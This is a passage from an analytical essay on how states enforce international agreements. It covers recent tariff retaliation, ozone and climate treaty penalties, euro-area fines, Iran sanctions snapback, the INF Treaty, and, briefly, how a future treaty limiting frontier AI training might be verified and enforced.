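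In October 2025 China extended its rare-earth export controls to many products made abroad with Chinese materials. President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. Later that month he and President Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April licence requirements, and the United States cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*.

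The sequence suggests that the mineral controls gave China real bargaining power. They may be more useful as a threat than as a lasting sanction, though, because foreign buyers will respond by building up stocks and opening mines and refineries elsewhere, and each new supplier weakens China's later threats. American officials are already urging other countries to take these steps.

Both governments have kept the truce short. China has extended its suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has also suspended until 27 January a separate ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China adopted that ban in December 2024, apparently in response to American restrictions on chip exports. When the United States proposed a new 20% tariff in November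 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry asked for talks and reserved the right to respond.

### The European Union's unused list

The EU prepared large-scale retaliation but did not carry it out. On 24 July 2025 it adopted tariffs covering up to €93 billion of American goods. Three days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Trump reached a deal at Turnberry in Scotland that limited American tariffs on most European goods to 15%, and the EU suspended its measures. The Commission calls them "rebalancing measures", but so far the EU has used them mainly as a threat.

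European officials spoke openly about the cost of a trade war. In March 2025, von der Leyen described tariffs as taxes that are bad for businesses and worse for consumers. After the Turnberry deal, Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that a 30% American tariff would have put close to five million European jobs at risk. His figure was for an American tariff, so it does not show that Europe feared the effects of its own. But exporters' fear of escalation had already influenced the EU's choices. In April 2025, the EU left bourbon off an earlier list of retaliatory tariffs after Trump threatened a 200% tariff on European wine and spirits.

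The suspension now has no end date, though the Commission can reactivate the tariffs at any time, according to The Brussels Times' *EU’s €93b US import measures suspended indefinitely after political breakthrough*. The EU has also kept its tariffs from the aircraft dispute suspended since 2021 under a truce with the United States. The WTO had authorised those tariffs, so a lack of legal permission cannot fully explain European restraint.

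In November 2026, the United States proposed a 15% tariff over alleged excess factory capacity. The European Commission rejected the accusation but offered further talks. Frankl (2026), in *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*, reports that the Commission insisted on the tariff ceiling agreed at Turnberry. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, called for rapid countermeasures if the United States broke the deal. By 1 December, American duties on steel and aluminium had reached 50%, and Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026) left open whether the EU would retaliate.

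### Canada's change of course

In March 2025 Canada put 25% tariffs on C$30 billion of American goods, and it later added tariffs on metals and cars. Mark Carney, who became prime minister that month, said he wanted retaliation to have the greatest effect in the United States and the least in Canada. He also said an economy a tenth the size of America's could match American tariffs only up to a point. In September 2025 he withdrew most of the tariffs but kept those on metals and cars.

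Restraint did not bring a settlement. Talks collapsed in August 2026, and Trump imposed 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods (The New Indian Express, *Carney says Trump’s tariffs hurt Americans as US Embassy alleges Canadian interference*). Canada responded with dollar-for-dollar tariffs on about 700 American products (Van Dyk and Ha, 2026, *Canada outlines U.S. counter-tariffs on products like makeup, smartphones, changes to EI*).

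This time Carney acknowledged that Canadians would not be spared. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada hits back with counter-tariffs; new EU alliance in the works* (2026) reports that he warned of tough times ahead when the tariffs began on 8 September. In October he said that tariffs weakened Canadian industries and left families with less choice, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *كارني*.

Canada's government has tried to limit the damage. It promised support for workers and businesses when it announced the tariffs, and in October it joined Ontario in a C$8.7 billion plan for the steel, car and mining industries. TNOnline's *Canadá amplia escopo de programa de alívio tarifário a bens não siderúrgicos* reports that in November the government extended tariff relief for many American goods to June 2028 and added products in short supply. It also withdrew relief from some goods that Canadian firms make, such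 as certain trailers. Canada is keeping tariffs that protect its own producers and removing them from goods for which buyers have few alternatives.

Talks continue, but Trump has said that tariffs on Canadian cars and steel will rise to 50% on 1 January 2027, according to The Rio Times' *USA & Canada Intelligence Brief* (2026).

### Why the three responses differed

In early December 2026 the position was as follows:

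| Sender | Main retaliation | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| China | Matching tariffs and mineral export controls | 10% tariff and April 2025 licences in force, other measures suspended until January 2027 |
| European Union | Tariffs on up to €93 billion of American goods | Suspended without an end date |
| Canada | Dollar-for-dollar tariffs on about 700 American products | In force, with exemptions |

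These outcomes do not show that retaliation gets a better deal. The average American tariff on Chinese goods was still 47% after the Busan truce, while the EU got a 15% ceiling on most goods without imposing its retaliatory tariffs. But China already faced high American tariffs before 2025, and without its retaliation the United States might have kept the much higher rates of April 2025. The EU's threat to retaliate may also have helped it at Turnberry.

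Differences in how much retaliation would hurt each economy explain part of the pattern. China had a sanction that hurt the United States badly and itself only slightly. The EU has a large market, but its members rely on American military support and export more goods to the United States than they import from it, so the United States had other ways to retaliate.

Canada's response is difficult to reconcile with the claim that governments avoid costs when they can. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States and should have been the least willing of the three to escalate, yet it imposed broad tariffs while its prime minister warned of the hardship. Public anger may have made backing down worse for the government than imposing tariffs, because the trade war and Trump's talk of making Canada the 51st state had stirred up Canadian nationalism. Few governments that break a trade agreement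 also threaten to annex the other party, so governments in more ordinary disputes may not respond as Canada did.

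## Penalties in environmental, fiscal and nuclear agreements

Canada's tariffs hurt Canadians, and its government had to decide to impose them when the dispute was already under way. Treaty designers can try to avoid the first problem by choosing a penalty that does little harm to the states imposing it, or even benefits them. They can try to avoid the second by fixing the penalty in advance, so that nobody has to make a painful decision after a breach. The treaty that protects the ozone layer took the first approach. The Kyoto Protocol, the euro area's budget rules and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran took the second, and each ran into trouble where enforcement still required someone to act.

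### A trade ban that members wanted to apply

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members may not trade these chemicals, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. In a study of the trade rules, Brack notes that a non-member can escape the restrictions by submitting data showing that it respects the same limits.

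The ban protects members as well as penalising outsiders. Suppose Northland joins, and its refrigerator makers switch to a substitute that adds €10 to each refrigerator's cost. Southland stays out, and its makers keep using CFCs. Without the ban, Southland's cheaper refrigerators would take part of Northland's market. Northland would lose factories, and some of the pollution it had paid to prevent would move to Southland, an effect economists call leakage. With the ban, Northland's shoppers pay the extra €10, but its makers keep their customers and its switch away from CFCs does more to protect the ozone layer.

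Barrett argues that the members' threat was credible because carrying it out would have let them avoid leakage. He reports that they never had to do so, because the threat alone persuaded countries to join. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

According to Brack, the negotiators later disagreed about the ban's main purpose. Some thought it was to attract members, while others wanted to stop factories from moving abroad and saw the extra members as a side effect. The second purpose makes the ban more credible, because a ban that keeps factories at home is worth applying even if no outsider joins.

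But countries also had other reasons to join. Barrett points out that giving up CFCs was cheap compared with the skin cancer it prevented, and that the companies making CFCs were well placed to sell the substitutes. By July 2007 rich members had also paid $2.27 billion into a fund that covers poorer members' costs. It is therefore unclear from the treaty's success how much the ban achieved by itself.

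The Montreal Protocol's trade ban would be hard to copy for carbon dioxide. An inspector can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but steel made with coal power looks the same as steel made with hydropower. The Montreal negotiators had a similar problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them. They planned to ban trade in those too, but dropped the idea after experts judged it not feasible.

### A tariff that benefits the countries imposing it

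*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) avoids this problem by proposing a tariff that doesn't depend on how much carbon went into each product. Club members would keep their domestic price of carbon dioxide at or above an agreed level, such as $25 a tonne, through a tax or tradable permits. They would charge the same tariff, perhaps 2%, on all imports from non-members.

He argues that members would gain from imposing it, because foreign suppliers would cut their prices, which economists call an improvement in the members' terms of trade. A low tariff is most likely to leave the importing country better off because, in a simple market, the gain from cheaper imports grows in proportion to the tariff, while the loss from purchases that buyers give up grows with its square (Hagen and Schneider, 2017, *Boon or Bane?*).

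In the example of Northland's lamps, a 20% tariff cost Northland €20 million in lost purchases when Southland's makers did not cut their price. A 2% tariff would cost it only €0.2 million. If the makers absorbed just a tenth of the 2% tariff, Northland would have a net gain of about €1.8 million. Nordhaus's argument can therefore hold despite the finding that American buyers paid around 90% of recent tariffs, though the sender would gain little.

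His estimates of the gain look too high. In his model, a 1% American tariff on Chinese goods raises US national income by 0.1%, or roughly $13 billion in 2011. But the United States imported about $400 billion of goods from China that year, so the tariff could have collected at most about $4 billion. The published percentage may be a misprint.

The model, called C-DICE, divides the world into 15 regions, which join the club if membership makes them better off. Nordhaus tested 44 versions of the club, combining carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 with tariffs from 0% to 10%. For each version, he used a computer to search for a set of members that no region or group of regions would want to change by joining or leaving.

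He gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join when all other rich countries are members and the carbon price is $25. Its yearly gains and losses, in billions of dollars, would be:

| Tariff on non-members | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The United States does better outside the club when there is no tariff, because it benefits from other countries' emissions cuts and pays for hardly any of its own, but a 4% tariff makes joining the better choice. Of the $44.1 billion it gains by joining, $36.7 billion supposedly comes from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Even without that revenue, joining would leave it $7.4 billion better off, because outside the club it would lose $15.6 billion to members' tariffs. This helps explain why Nordhaus's results barely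 change when he varies his assumption about the most profitable tariff by a factor of six.

No region joins in any version without a tariff. At a carbon price of $12.50 or $25, tariffs of 2% or 3% are enough to bring every region in. At $50, a 5% tariff secures more than 90% of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10% tariff does not bring every region in, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the loss from being outside stays the same. Canada joins in 88% of all the versions with a tariff, China in 63%, and South Africa, which depends heavily on coal, in 45%.

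The climate club is still a proposal. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) sets out a recent version, with a general tariff surcharge of at most 10% on non-members and much higher tariffs on carbon-intensive goods.

### What changes when outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumes that governments would amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliatory tariffs by outsiders. Hagen and Schneider drop this assumption. Their simplest model has N identical countries, k of them in the club, and every member exchanges tariffs with every outsider. A tariff harms its target more than it benefits the country imposing it, so each exchange leaves both countries worse off.

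A member exchanges tariffs with the N − k outsiders. If it left, it would instead exchange tariffs with the k − 1 remaining members. The tariffs therefore give it a reason to stay only if k − 1 is larger than N − k, or

k > (N + 1)/2.

The same tariffs that hold a large club together would break up a small one. Suppose there are ten countries, and each exchange of tariffs between a member and an outsider costs each country 2. In a club of four, a member loses 12 in its disputes with the six outsiders but would lose only 6 if it left, from disputes with the three remaining members. In a club of eight, a member loses 4 by staying and would lose 14 by leaving.

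Hagen and Schneider also simulate the club with trade data for Nordhaus's 15 regions. With a 2% tariff, a global climate cost of $25 per tonne and retaliation, starting a club alone would cost the United States about $10 billion a year and China about $30 billion. The large economies would all stay in a club that already included everyone, but having no club would also be stable. According to a summary by the Berlin School of Economics, the study's 2021 published version finds that such sanctions cannot work unless both Europe and the United States belong to the club.

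Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, also allow outsiders to retaliate but reach a more hopeful result. In their model, a core group of countries commits first, and the others then decide whether to join. The core sets the highest carbon price at which all of them will join. If the EU and the United States form the core, that price is $53 a tonne and world emissions fall by 18.6%. Adding China to the core raises the price to $89 and the fall in emissions to 28%, which is 68% of the ideal reduction.

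The two studies can be reconciled. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assume that a powerful group has already agreed to act, while Hagen and Schneider show why such a group may never form. Members in the 2025 study can also choose the tariffs that benefit them most at outsiders' expense, instead of a uniform 2% or 3%. Bourany (2024) finds that the best club would need a 50% tariff and a carbon tax of $110 a tonne, and would leave out several fossil fuel producers. A 50% tariff would be costly for the countries imposing it.

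Sanctions may not work at all against a very large country outside an agreement. Hagen and Schneider cite a study by Christoph Böhringer and Thomas Rutherford, which found that even a trade war would not credibly force the United States back into the Paris climate agreement, because of US power in world markets.

### Denying the benefits of membership

The ozone treaty and the climate club both use what Hathaway and Shapiro, in *Outcasting* (2011), call outcasting, which means denying an offender the benefits of cooperation and membership instead of using physical force. Hathaway and Shapiro trace the practice back to medieval Iceland and church law, and use it to argue that a legal system does not need its own police. Their summary for the international law blog Opinio Juris, also titled *Outcasting* (2011), gives the WTO as an example.

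How much outcasting hurts the group depends on how much the group needs the offender. A library that bars one reader loses almost nothing, but a group of countries that shuts out its main gas supplier may run short of heating fuel in winter. Outcasting also requires a benefit that the group can withhold. Nobody can exclude a country from a more stable climate, so Nordhaus's club has to withhold tariff-free trade instead.

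### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's withdrawal

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for most industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012 and let them trade unused allowances. If a country exceeded its limit, a compliance committee would deduct 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period and suspend its right to sell allowances.

The deduction did not hurt the other members, but it relied on the offender to punish itself. As Barrett pointed out in 2008, the offender could refuse to accept a limit for the next period unless the limit was loose enough to cancel the penalty. It could also break the next limit and postpone the deduction again. The rules were also not legally binding, because making them binding required an amendment that the members never adopted.

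Suspending a country from trading was a form of outcasting that would have cost other members money, because barring a large seller would have raised the price of allowances for every country that needed to buy them. Barrett therefore doubted that members would support this penalty in important cases. The committee did suspend several countries, including Greece, Romania and Ukraine, but over problems with their emissions records that they could correct fairly quickly.

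Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2005 its emissions were about 30% above that target, and the government had given up on meeting it. In December 2011 the government announced that Canada would leave the treaty. The environment minister said compliance would cost about C$14 billion, because Canada would have had to buy allowances abroad. The withdrawal took effect a year later, two weeks before the commitment period ended, so the compliance committee never ruled on Canada's excess emissions.

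Canada faced no penalty for leaving, and no other member imposed trade sanctions on it. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but refused limits for the next period, so if they had exceeded their limits in the first period, the committee would have had no later allowance to reduce. A penalty that applies only to future membership cannot deter a country willing to give up that membership.

### Fines in the euro area

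European Union rules generally require governments to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. In November 2003 the finance ministers declined to move France and Germany closer to a fine. Each step toward a fine needed a qualified majority, which is a large majority of votes weighted by country size. Some of the ministers voting could expect to need the same leniency later.

In 2011 the EU reversed the voting rule on fines for countries that use the euro. A fine recommended by the European Commission, the EU's executive, now takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days, so a few friendly governments can no longer block it.

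The new procedure had its first serious test in 2016. Spain's deficit in 2015 had been about 5% of GDP and Portugal's 4.4%. In July the finance ministers found that neither country had done enough to reduce its deficit. The rules provided for a fine of up to 0.2% of GDP, about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal, but let the Commission reduce or cancel a fine in exceptional circumstances or at the government's reasoned request. Both governments submitted reasoned requests, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers let the recommendation stand in August.

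The fines would have cost the rest of the euro area almost nothing, and the money would have gone to its rescue fund. But the commissioners had political reasons to hold back. Britain had voted to leave the EU in June, Spain had only a caretaker government after two inconclusive elections, and people in the two countries facing fines had lived through years of spending cuts. A fine would also have increased the deficit of the government that paid it.

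The reform had moved much of the decision from the ministers to the Commission, which had its own reasons to avoid conflict. When the EU revised the rules in 2024, it had still never fined a government for its deficit. It had used the 2011 rules to fine Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018, in each case for false statistics from one region. These fines were much smaller than a deficit fine would have been, and governments can less easily blame a recession for false statistics than for a deficit.

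### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto any later attempt to restore the United Nations sanctions, so Security Council Resolution 2231 set up a procedure, which diplomats call snapback, that no veto could block. If a party to the agreement formally complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

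The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the nuclear limits the following year. The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, but most of the Council replied that it no longer had the right to. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. International inspectors estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% that June, although the agreement had allowed enrichment only to 3.67%.

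To restore the sanctions, the three governments needed only to send a letter and oppose any attempt to keep them lifted. American sanctions had already reduced their trade with Iran to very little, so they risked only small economic losses. They had more reason to fear that Iran would restrict inspections further or abandon negotiations, which helps explain why they waited about six years after Iran's first breaches. Even a penalty that no one can veto gives little protection if the governments entitled to trigger it fear the consequences.

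The Council twice voted down resolutions that would have delayed or stopped the sanctions, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. The EU restored its own economic sanctions two days later. Russia and China called the snapback legally invalid and refused to recognise the UN measures. In October they joined Iran in telling the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired.

Russia and China's refusal mattered because UN sanctions rely on each state to stop arms sales and freeze assets within its own territory. Russia is a major arms exporter, and China buys most of Iran's oil, although the UN sanctions do not ban oil purchases in general. The procedure prevented both countries from vetoing the sanctions but could not make either carry them out. The sanctions also did not bring Iran back into compliance in the months that followed. In November Iran renounced an inspection agreement it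 had made in September.

### Deposits and compensation funds

A deposit would avoid the need to find governments willing to enforce a penalty. Each state would pay money to a neutral institution when it signed an agreement and lose the money if it broke its promises. If Southland could gain €30 million by cheating, and the institution had an 80% chance of detecting the breach and keeping the deposit, a deposit of more than €37.5 million would deter it. Northland's shoppers and firms would lose nothing, and Northland could receive the money as compensation. The institution could also keep the deposit of a state that left early, so that a state could not escape the penalty as Canada did.

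The institution would still need to be safe from political pressure and have a trusted way to establish a breach. Governments might also refuse to pay large deposits, especially if they thought they might want to cheat. If a breach brings in €30 million every year, a deposit that covers only one year is too small.

Governments have tried parts of this design. The euro area's rules provide for deposits that can become fines, but no government has had to pay one. The closest example is the 1981 settlement of the hostage crisis between Iran and the United States. The two governments put $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets into an account to pay Americans who won claims against Iran before a special tribunal, and Iran promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The money already in the account was a much better guarantee than the promise to add more. American claimants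 received more than $2 billion, but Iran stopped refilling the account in the 1990s, and the tribunal ruled in 2000 that Iran had broken its promise.

A compensation fund addresses a different problem, opposition from organised groups in the sender's own country, by using taxes to cover their losses. Governments have often paid such compensation after the harm began, as the EU did with energy bills in 2022. The United States paid its farmers roughly $23 billion after China and others retaliated against its tariffs in 2018.

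Governments less often promise compensation in advance. After President Carter's grain embargo, Congress passed a law in 1981 that required the government to compensate farmers if it blocked sales of particular crops to a country for reasons of foreign policy. No later embargo appears to have triggered it. Congress wanted to protect farmers from embargoes, and the prospect of having to pay them large sums gives a president another reason not to impose one. If a government had already set the money aside in a fund, it would avoid this effect, at least until the money ran out. No major treaty appears to require its members to keep such a fund.

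### Breaches by states that cannot comply

Deposits and tariffs deter a government that could comply but would rather not. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), argue that such governments are the exception and that states usually mean to keep the treaties they sign. They attribute most breaches to ambiguous text, a lack of money or administrative ability, or change that takes longer than the negotiators expected. They therefore recommend reporting, technical help and talks over disputed terms. They regard sanctions as expensive for the state imposing them and usually a waste of time.

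George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accept that states comply with most treaties but argue that most treaties require little of them. They measure the depth of a treaty by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. States can usually gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so preventing cheating takes a larger penalty.

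Suppose Southland would cut its pollution by 10% without any treaty. If a treaty requires 11%, cheating might save it €1 million, and almost any penalty would deter it. If the treaty requires 40%, cheating might save it €100 million, and a €20 million penalty would not deter it even if the penalty were certain to be imposed. An observer who saw perfect compliance with the first treaty might wrongly conclude that the second needed no penalties.

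Climate policy offers some support for this reply. Barrett notes that all parties comply with the UN's 1992 climate convention, but it does not require anyone to reduce emissions. Around 1990, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut emissions by 20% by 2005, with no penalty for failure, and none of them did so. In a wider review of environmental treaties, cited by Nordhaus, Barrett found very few that made countries contribute much more to a global public good than they would have alone. Those that succeeded included penalties from outside the treaty's own subject, such as trade restrictions.

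These examples do not prove that a lack of penalties caused the failures. The countries also struggled to change their energy systems, and nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty. Penalties can also make a treaty shallower, because governments that expect to face them may insist on easier targets, as Barrett warns.

The two explanations also apply to different breaches. Canada could have bought allowances but chose to save the money. Greece's poor emissions records look much more like an administrative failure. Spain and Portugal fall between the two, since a government can cut its deficit in a weak economy but may do considerable damage by cutting it quickly.

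In 1995 Russia announced that it could not meet the ozone treaty's 1996 deadline to stop making CFCs. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and made international aid conditional on better information about its production. Donors then helped pay to close the factories, and Russian production ended in 2000. Aid alone might have rewarded Russia for delay, while a full trade ban would have punished it for failing to do something it could not yet afford. Offering to pay for compliance also tests a government's excuse, because a government that refuses can no longer blame a lack of money.

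## Answering a breach by breaking the same rule

Retaliation in kind uses reciprocity as a penalty. When one state breaks a rule, the others stop obeying it too, and they can say that the violator ended the exchange first.

How much a state harms itself by answering a breach in kind depends on what the rule protects. If Northland withdraws a tariff cut because Southland has withdrawn its own, Northland loses money. If the two have agreed to clean up a shared river and Northland goes back to dumping waste in it, Northland pollutes its own people's drinking water. Arms agreements lie somewhere in between, because new missiles may protect a state's population but can also make a war more likely or more destructive.

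### What the law allows

The main rule is Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980. If one of two parties to a treaty commits a "material breach", the other may suspend or end the treaty. A breach is material if the state repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, so a late report would not normally count.

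When a treaty has more than two members, the others can suspend or end it if they all agree. A state especially affected by the breach may also suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent member may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, since a state that keeps disarming while another rearms is in danger whatever the remaining members do.

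Article 60 does not let states suspend the protection of people under humanitarian treaties. If an enemy mistreats prisoners of war, a government may not respond by doing the same. The diplomats who negotiated the convention added this exception by 88 votes to none, with seven abstentions, according to the commentary in *Countermeasures*.

Countermeasures work differently, because the treaty stays in force and the injured state temporarily stops performing it. Under Article 50 of the articles on state responsibility, countermeasures may not violate the ban on force, fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules that prohibit reprisals, other rules that no treaty can override, or any procedure the two states have for settling their dispute. When Ethiopia suspended exchanges of prisoners of war, Eritrea argued that the suspension could not be justified as a countermeasure. In 2003 a claims commission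 called Eritrea's arguments well founded in law, though it did not find that Ethiopia had broken its duty to send prisoners home.

According to the commentary, a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate if it suspends the same obligation that the violator broke. But two other conditions make such a countermeasure hard to justify when the danger is shared. First, a countermeasure excuses a state's breach only toward the violator. If ten states have agreed to protect a sea and Northland resumes polluting it because Southland did, Northland also breaks its promise to the eight that did nothing wrong. Second, a countermeasure must be as reversible as possible, and Northland can't undo the pollution.

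### When matching a breach pays

Suppose each state gets 0 while both obey a rule. The table shows what each gets after Southland breaks it, first for a ban on missiles and then for a limit on a shared hazard.

| Northland's response | Missiles: Northland | Missiles: Southland | Hazard: Northland | Hazard: Southland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule | −10 | +5 | −4 | +2 |
| Breaks it too | −6 | −6 | −5 | −2 |

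In the missile case, Northland is much worse off if only Southland has missiles. Building its own missiles costs money and leaves both states in more danger, but it reduces Northland's loss from 10 to 6. Southland should therefore expect Northland to match the breach, which gives Southland good reason to respect the ban unless it can keep its lead for a long time before Northland catches up.

In the hazard case, each state's breach does 4 of damage to both states. Breaking the rule saves Southland 6 but Northland only 3. If Northland matched Southland's breach, Southland would lose by cheating. But Northland would lose 5 by matching the breach and only 4 by keeping the rule, so Southland can expect it to keep the rule and can cheat safely.

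A state benefits from matching a breach when it gains more from breaking the rule than it loses from the harm its own breach does at home. Some pollution meets this condition. In the earlier example based on Barrett's work, a country saved 3.5 by polluting and did itself only 1 of damage.

A threat to match can also go wrong when nobody has cheated. If Northland mistakenly concludes that Southland is building missiles, it will build its own, and Southland will then respond to a real breach.

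### Retaliating in the field that hurts less

A state that would suffer from matching a breach may prefer to break a different promise. Brookings' *Trade wars and trade laws* gives the example of two countries that have agreed to limit both carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide. If one country emits too much of one gas, the other prefers to retaliate with the other gas. The paper links sulphur dioxide to ozone depletion, which is doubtful, but the argument works for any two pollutants that do more damage per ton as emissions rise.

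Suppose the damage each country suffers from a gas equals the square of the two countries' total excess emissions of that gas. If Southland emits 2 extra units of the first gas, each country suffers 4 units of damage. If Northland retaliates by emitting 2 extra units of the same gas, the damage to each country rises to 16, an increase of 12. If Northland emits 2 extra units of the second gas instead, the damage to each rises by only 4.

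Suppose emitting the extra units saves Northland 5. Retaliating with the second gas then leaves Northland 1 better off, while retaliating with the first would leave it 7 worse off, so Southland can believe the threat to use the second gas. But if Southland saves 10 by breaching, it is still 2 ahead after that retaliation, whereas retaliation with the first gas would have left it 6 behind. The punishment Northland is willing to carry out is therefore too weak to deter Southland.

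This example is based on *Does Limited Punishment Limit the Scope for Cross-Retaliation?* (Chisik and Onder, 2017), which models tariffs between two countries that trade in two separate sectors. A country gains less from raising a tariff in a sector where its partner has already raised one, so after a breach it prefers to retaliate in the other sector. The violator prefers this too, because it suffers less. Both governments would therefore do better to rule out retaliation in the other sector in advance, if they are patient enough.

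Chisik and Onder's result is a reason for caution about the cross-retaliation that Ecuador and Antigua sought, but it doesn't fit those cases closely. Their model has two similar countries and two similar sectors. A small state that can do almost no harm with tariffs has little enforcement power to lose by switching to cross-retaliation.

### The missile treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

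The United States later accused Russia of secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably from the mid-2000s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States alleged that Russia first tested the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then allegedly tested it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher, and together the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied this and said the missile's longest flight had covered less than 480 kilometres.

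American officials spent more than five years trying to repair the treaty. They raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014. The treaty's compliance commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the dispute. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced economic measures against organisations involved in making the missile. It also announced research on an American equivalent, within the treaty's limits, and promised to stop both the measures and the research if Russia complied.

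In December 2018 the administration declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. Russia offered to display the missile, the 9M729, if the United States showed that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the 9M729. On 2 February 2019 both governments suspended the treaty, and the American withdrawal took effect six months later.

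The American threat to leave was easy to believe. In its defence law for 2018, Congress had already ordered work on a ground-launched missile (Arms Control Association, *The Post-INF Treaty Crisis*). President Trump also argued that the treaty put the United States at a disadvantage against China, which had never joined it (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*, 2019). But the concern about China made the threat less effective at getting Russia to comply, because Russia could not be sure that destroying its missile would save the treaty.

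Threatening to end a treaty does little to deter a government that would be glad to leave it, and Russia may not have wanted to save the INF Treaty. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, a collection of articles and podcasts, records that the Russian defence minister sounded out the United States about a possible Russian withdrawal as early as 2005.

The danger also fell mainly on America's allies. Missiles of this range fired from Russia can hit almost all of Europe but very little of the United States. NATO's defence ministers said in June 2019 that the alliance "will not mirror what Russia does" and did not intend to deploy new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. The countries most exposed to the Russian missile were reluctant to respond with similar missiles.

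Both sides then built weapons that the treaty would have banned. The Pentagon had requested nearly $100 million for three new missile systems (Reif and Bugos, *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*), and it tested a cruise missile within weeks of the withdrawal. The US Army now has the Typhon launcher, which fires Tomahawk missiles up to 1,800 kilometres, and took one to Japan for an exercise in 2025 (Báo Mới, *Chuyên gia Nga cảnh báo nguy cơ lớn*).

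Russia first used a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine in November 2024. Lewis and Stein (2024), in *The Oreshnik IRBM*, connect it to the Rubezh, which Russia developed while the treaty was in force, so the Oreshnik was not simply a response to the American withdrawal. In September 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence chief said that Russia had deployed a brigade equipped with Oreshniks in Belarus (Kyiv Independent, *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*).

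That month the Russian foreign ministry also objected to American launchers in Norway. It said that Russia's strategic forces were planning how to strike such sites if war broke out, according to *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026), a report by the state news agency Sputnik. When one side matches the other's missiles in an arms race, the country that hosts the new ones may be better able to hit back, but it also becomes a target.

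Matching a rival's weapons can lead to an agreement, though. In 1979 NATO responded to new Soviet SS-20 missiles by planning to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe while offering talks, which eventually produced the INF Treaty. But the SS-20s had broken no treaty, so NATO did not first have to rebuild trust after a breach. The Soviet Union also had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted arms reductions. The missiles built since 2019 have so far led to no new limits.

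### Resuming AI development as a punishment

A future agreement to limit frontier AI would raise the same problem. Suppose several states agree not to train models above a certain size and to let one another inspect for compliance. If one exceeds the limit, the others could start training larger models too and stop admitting inspectors. Article 60 would probably allow this if the breach changed every member's position, as a breach of a disarmament treaty can.

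Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, rely on this response in one version of their proposal. AI chips would carry a secure processor that could prove what the chips had been used for but would not stop a state from breaking the rules. Each state would comply because it expected the others to retaliate if it didn't, probably by ceasing to comply and verify. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that such retaliation would make the world more dangerous for everyone.

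They use a simple model to test whether the threat would be enough. Each state gets 1 under the agreement and W if it wins an AI race. It gets 0 if it loses, or if the race ends in a catastrophe such as a great power war or loss of control over AI. With r as the risk of catastrophe and p as the chance that the first state to cheat wins, cheating does not pay if

W × (1 − r) × p < 1.

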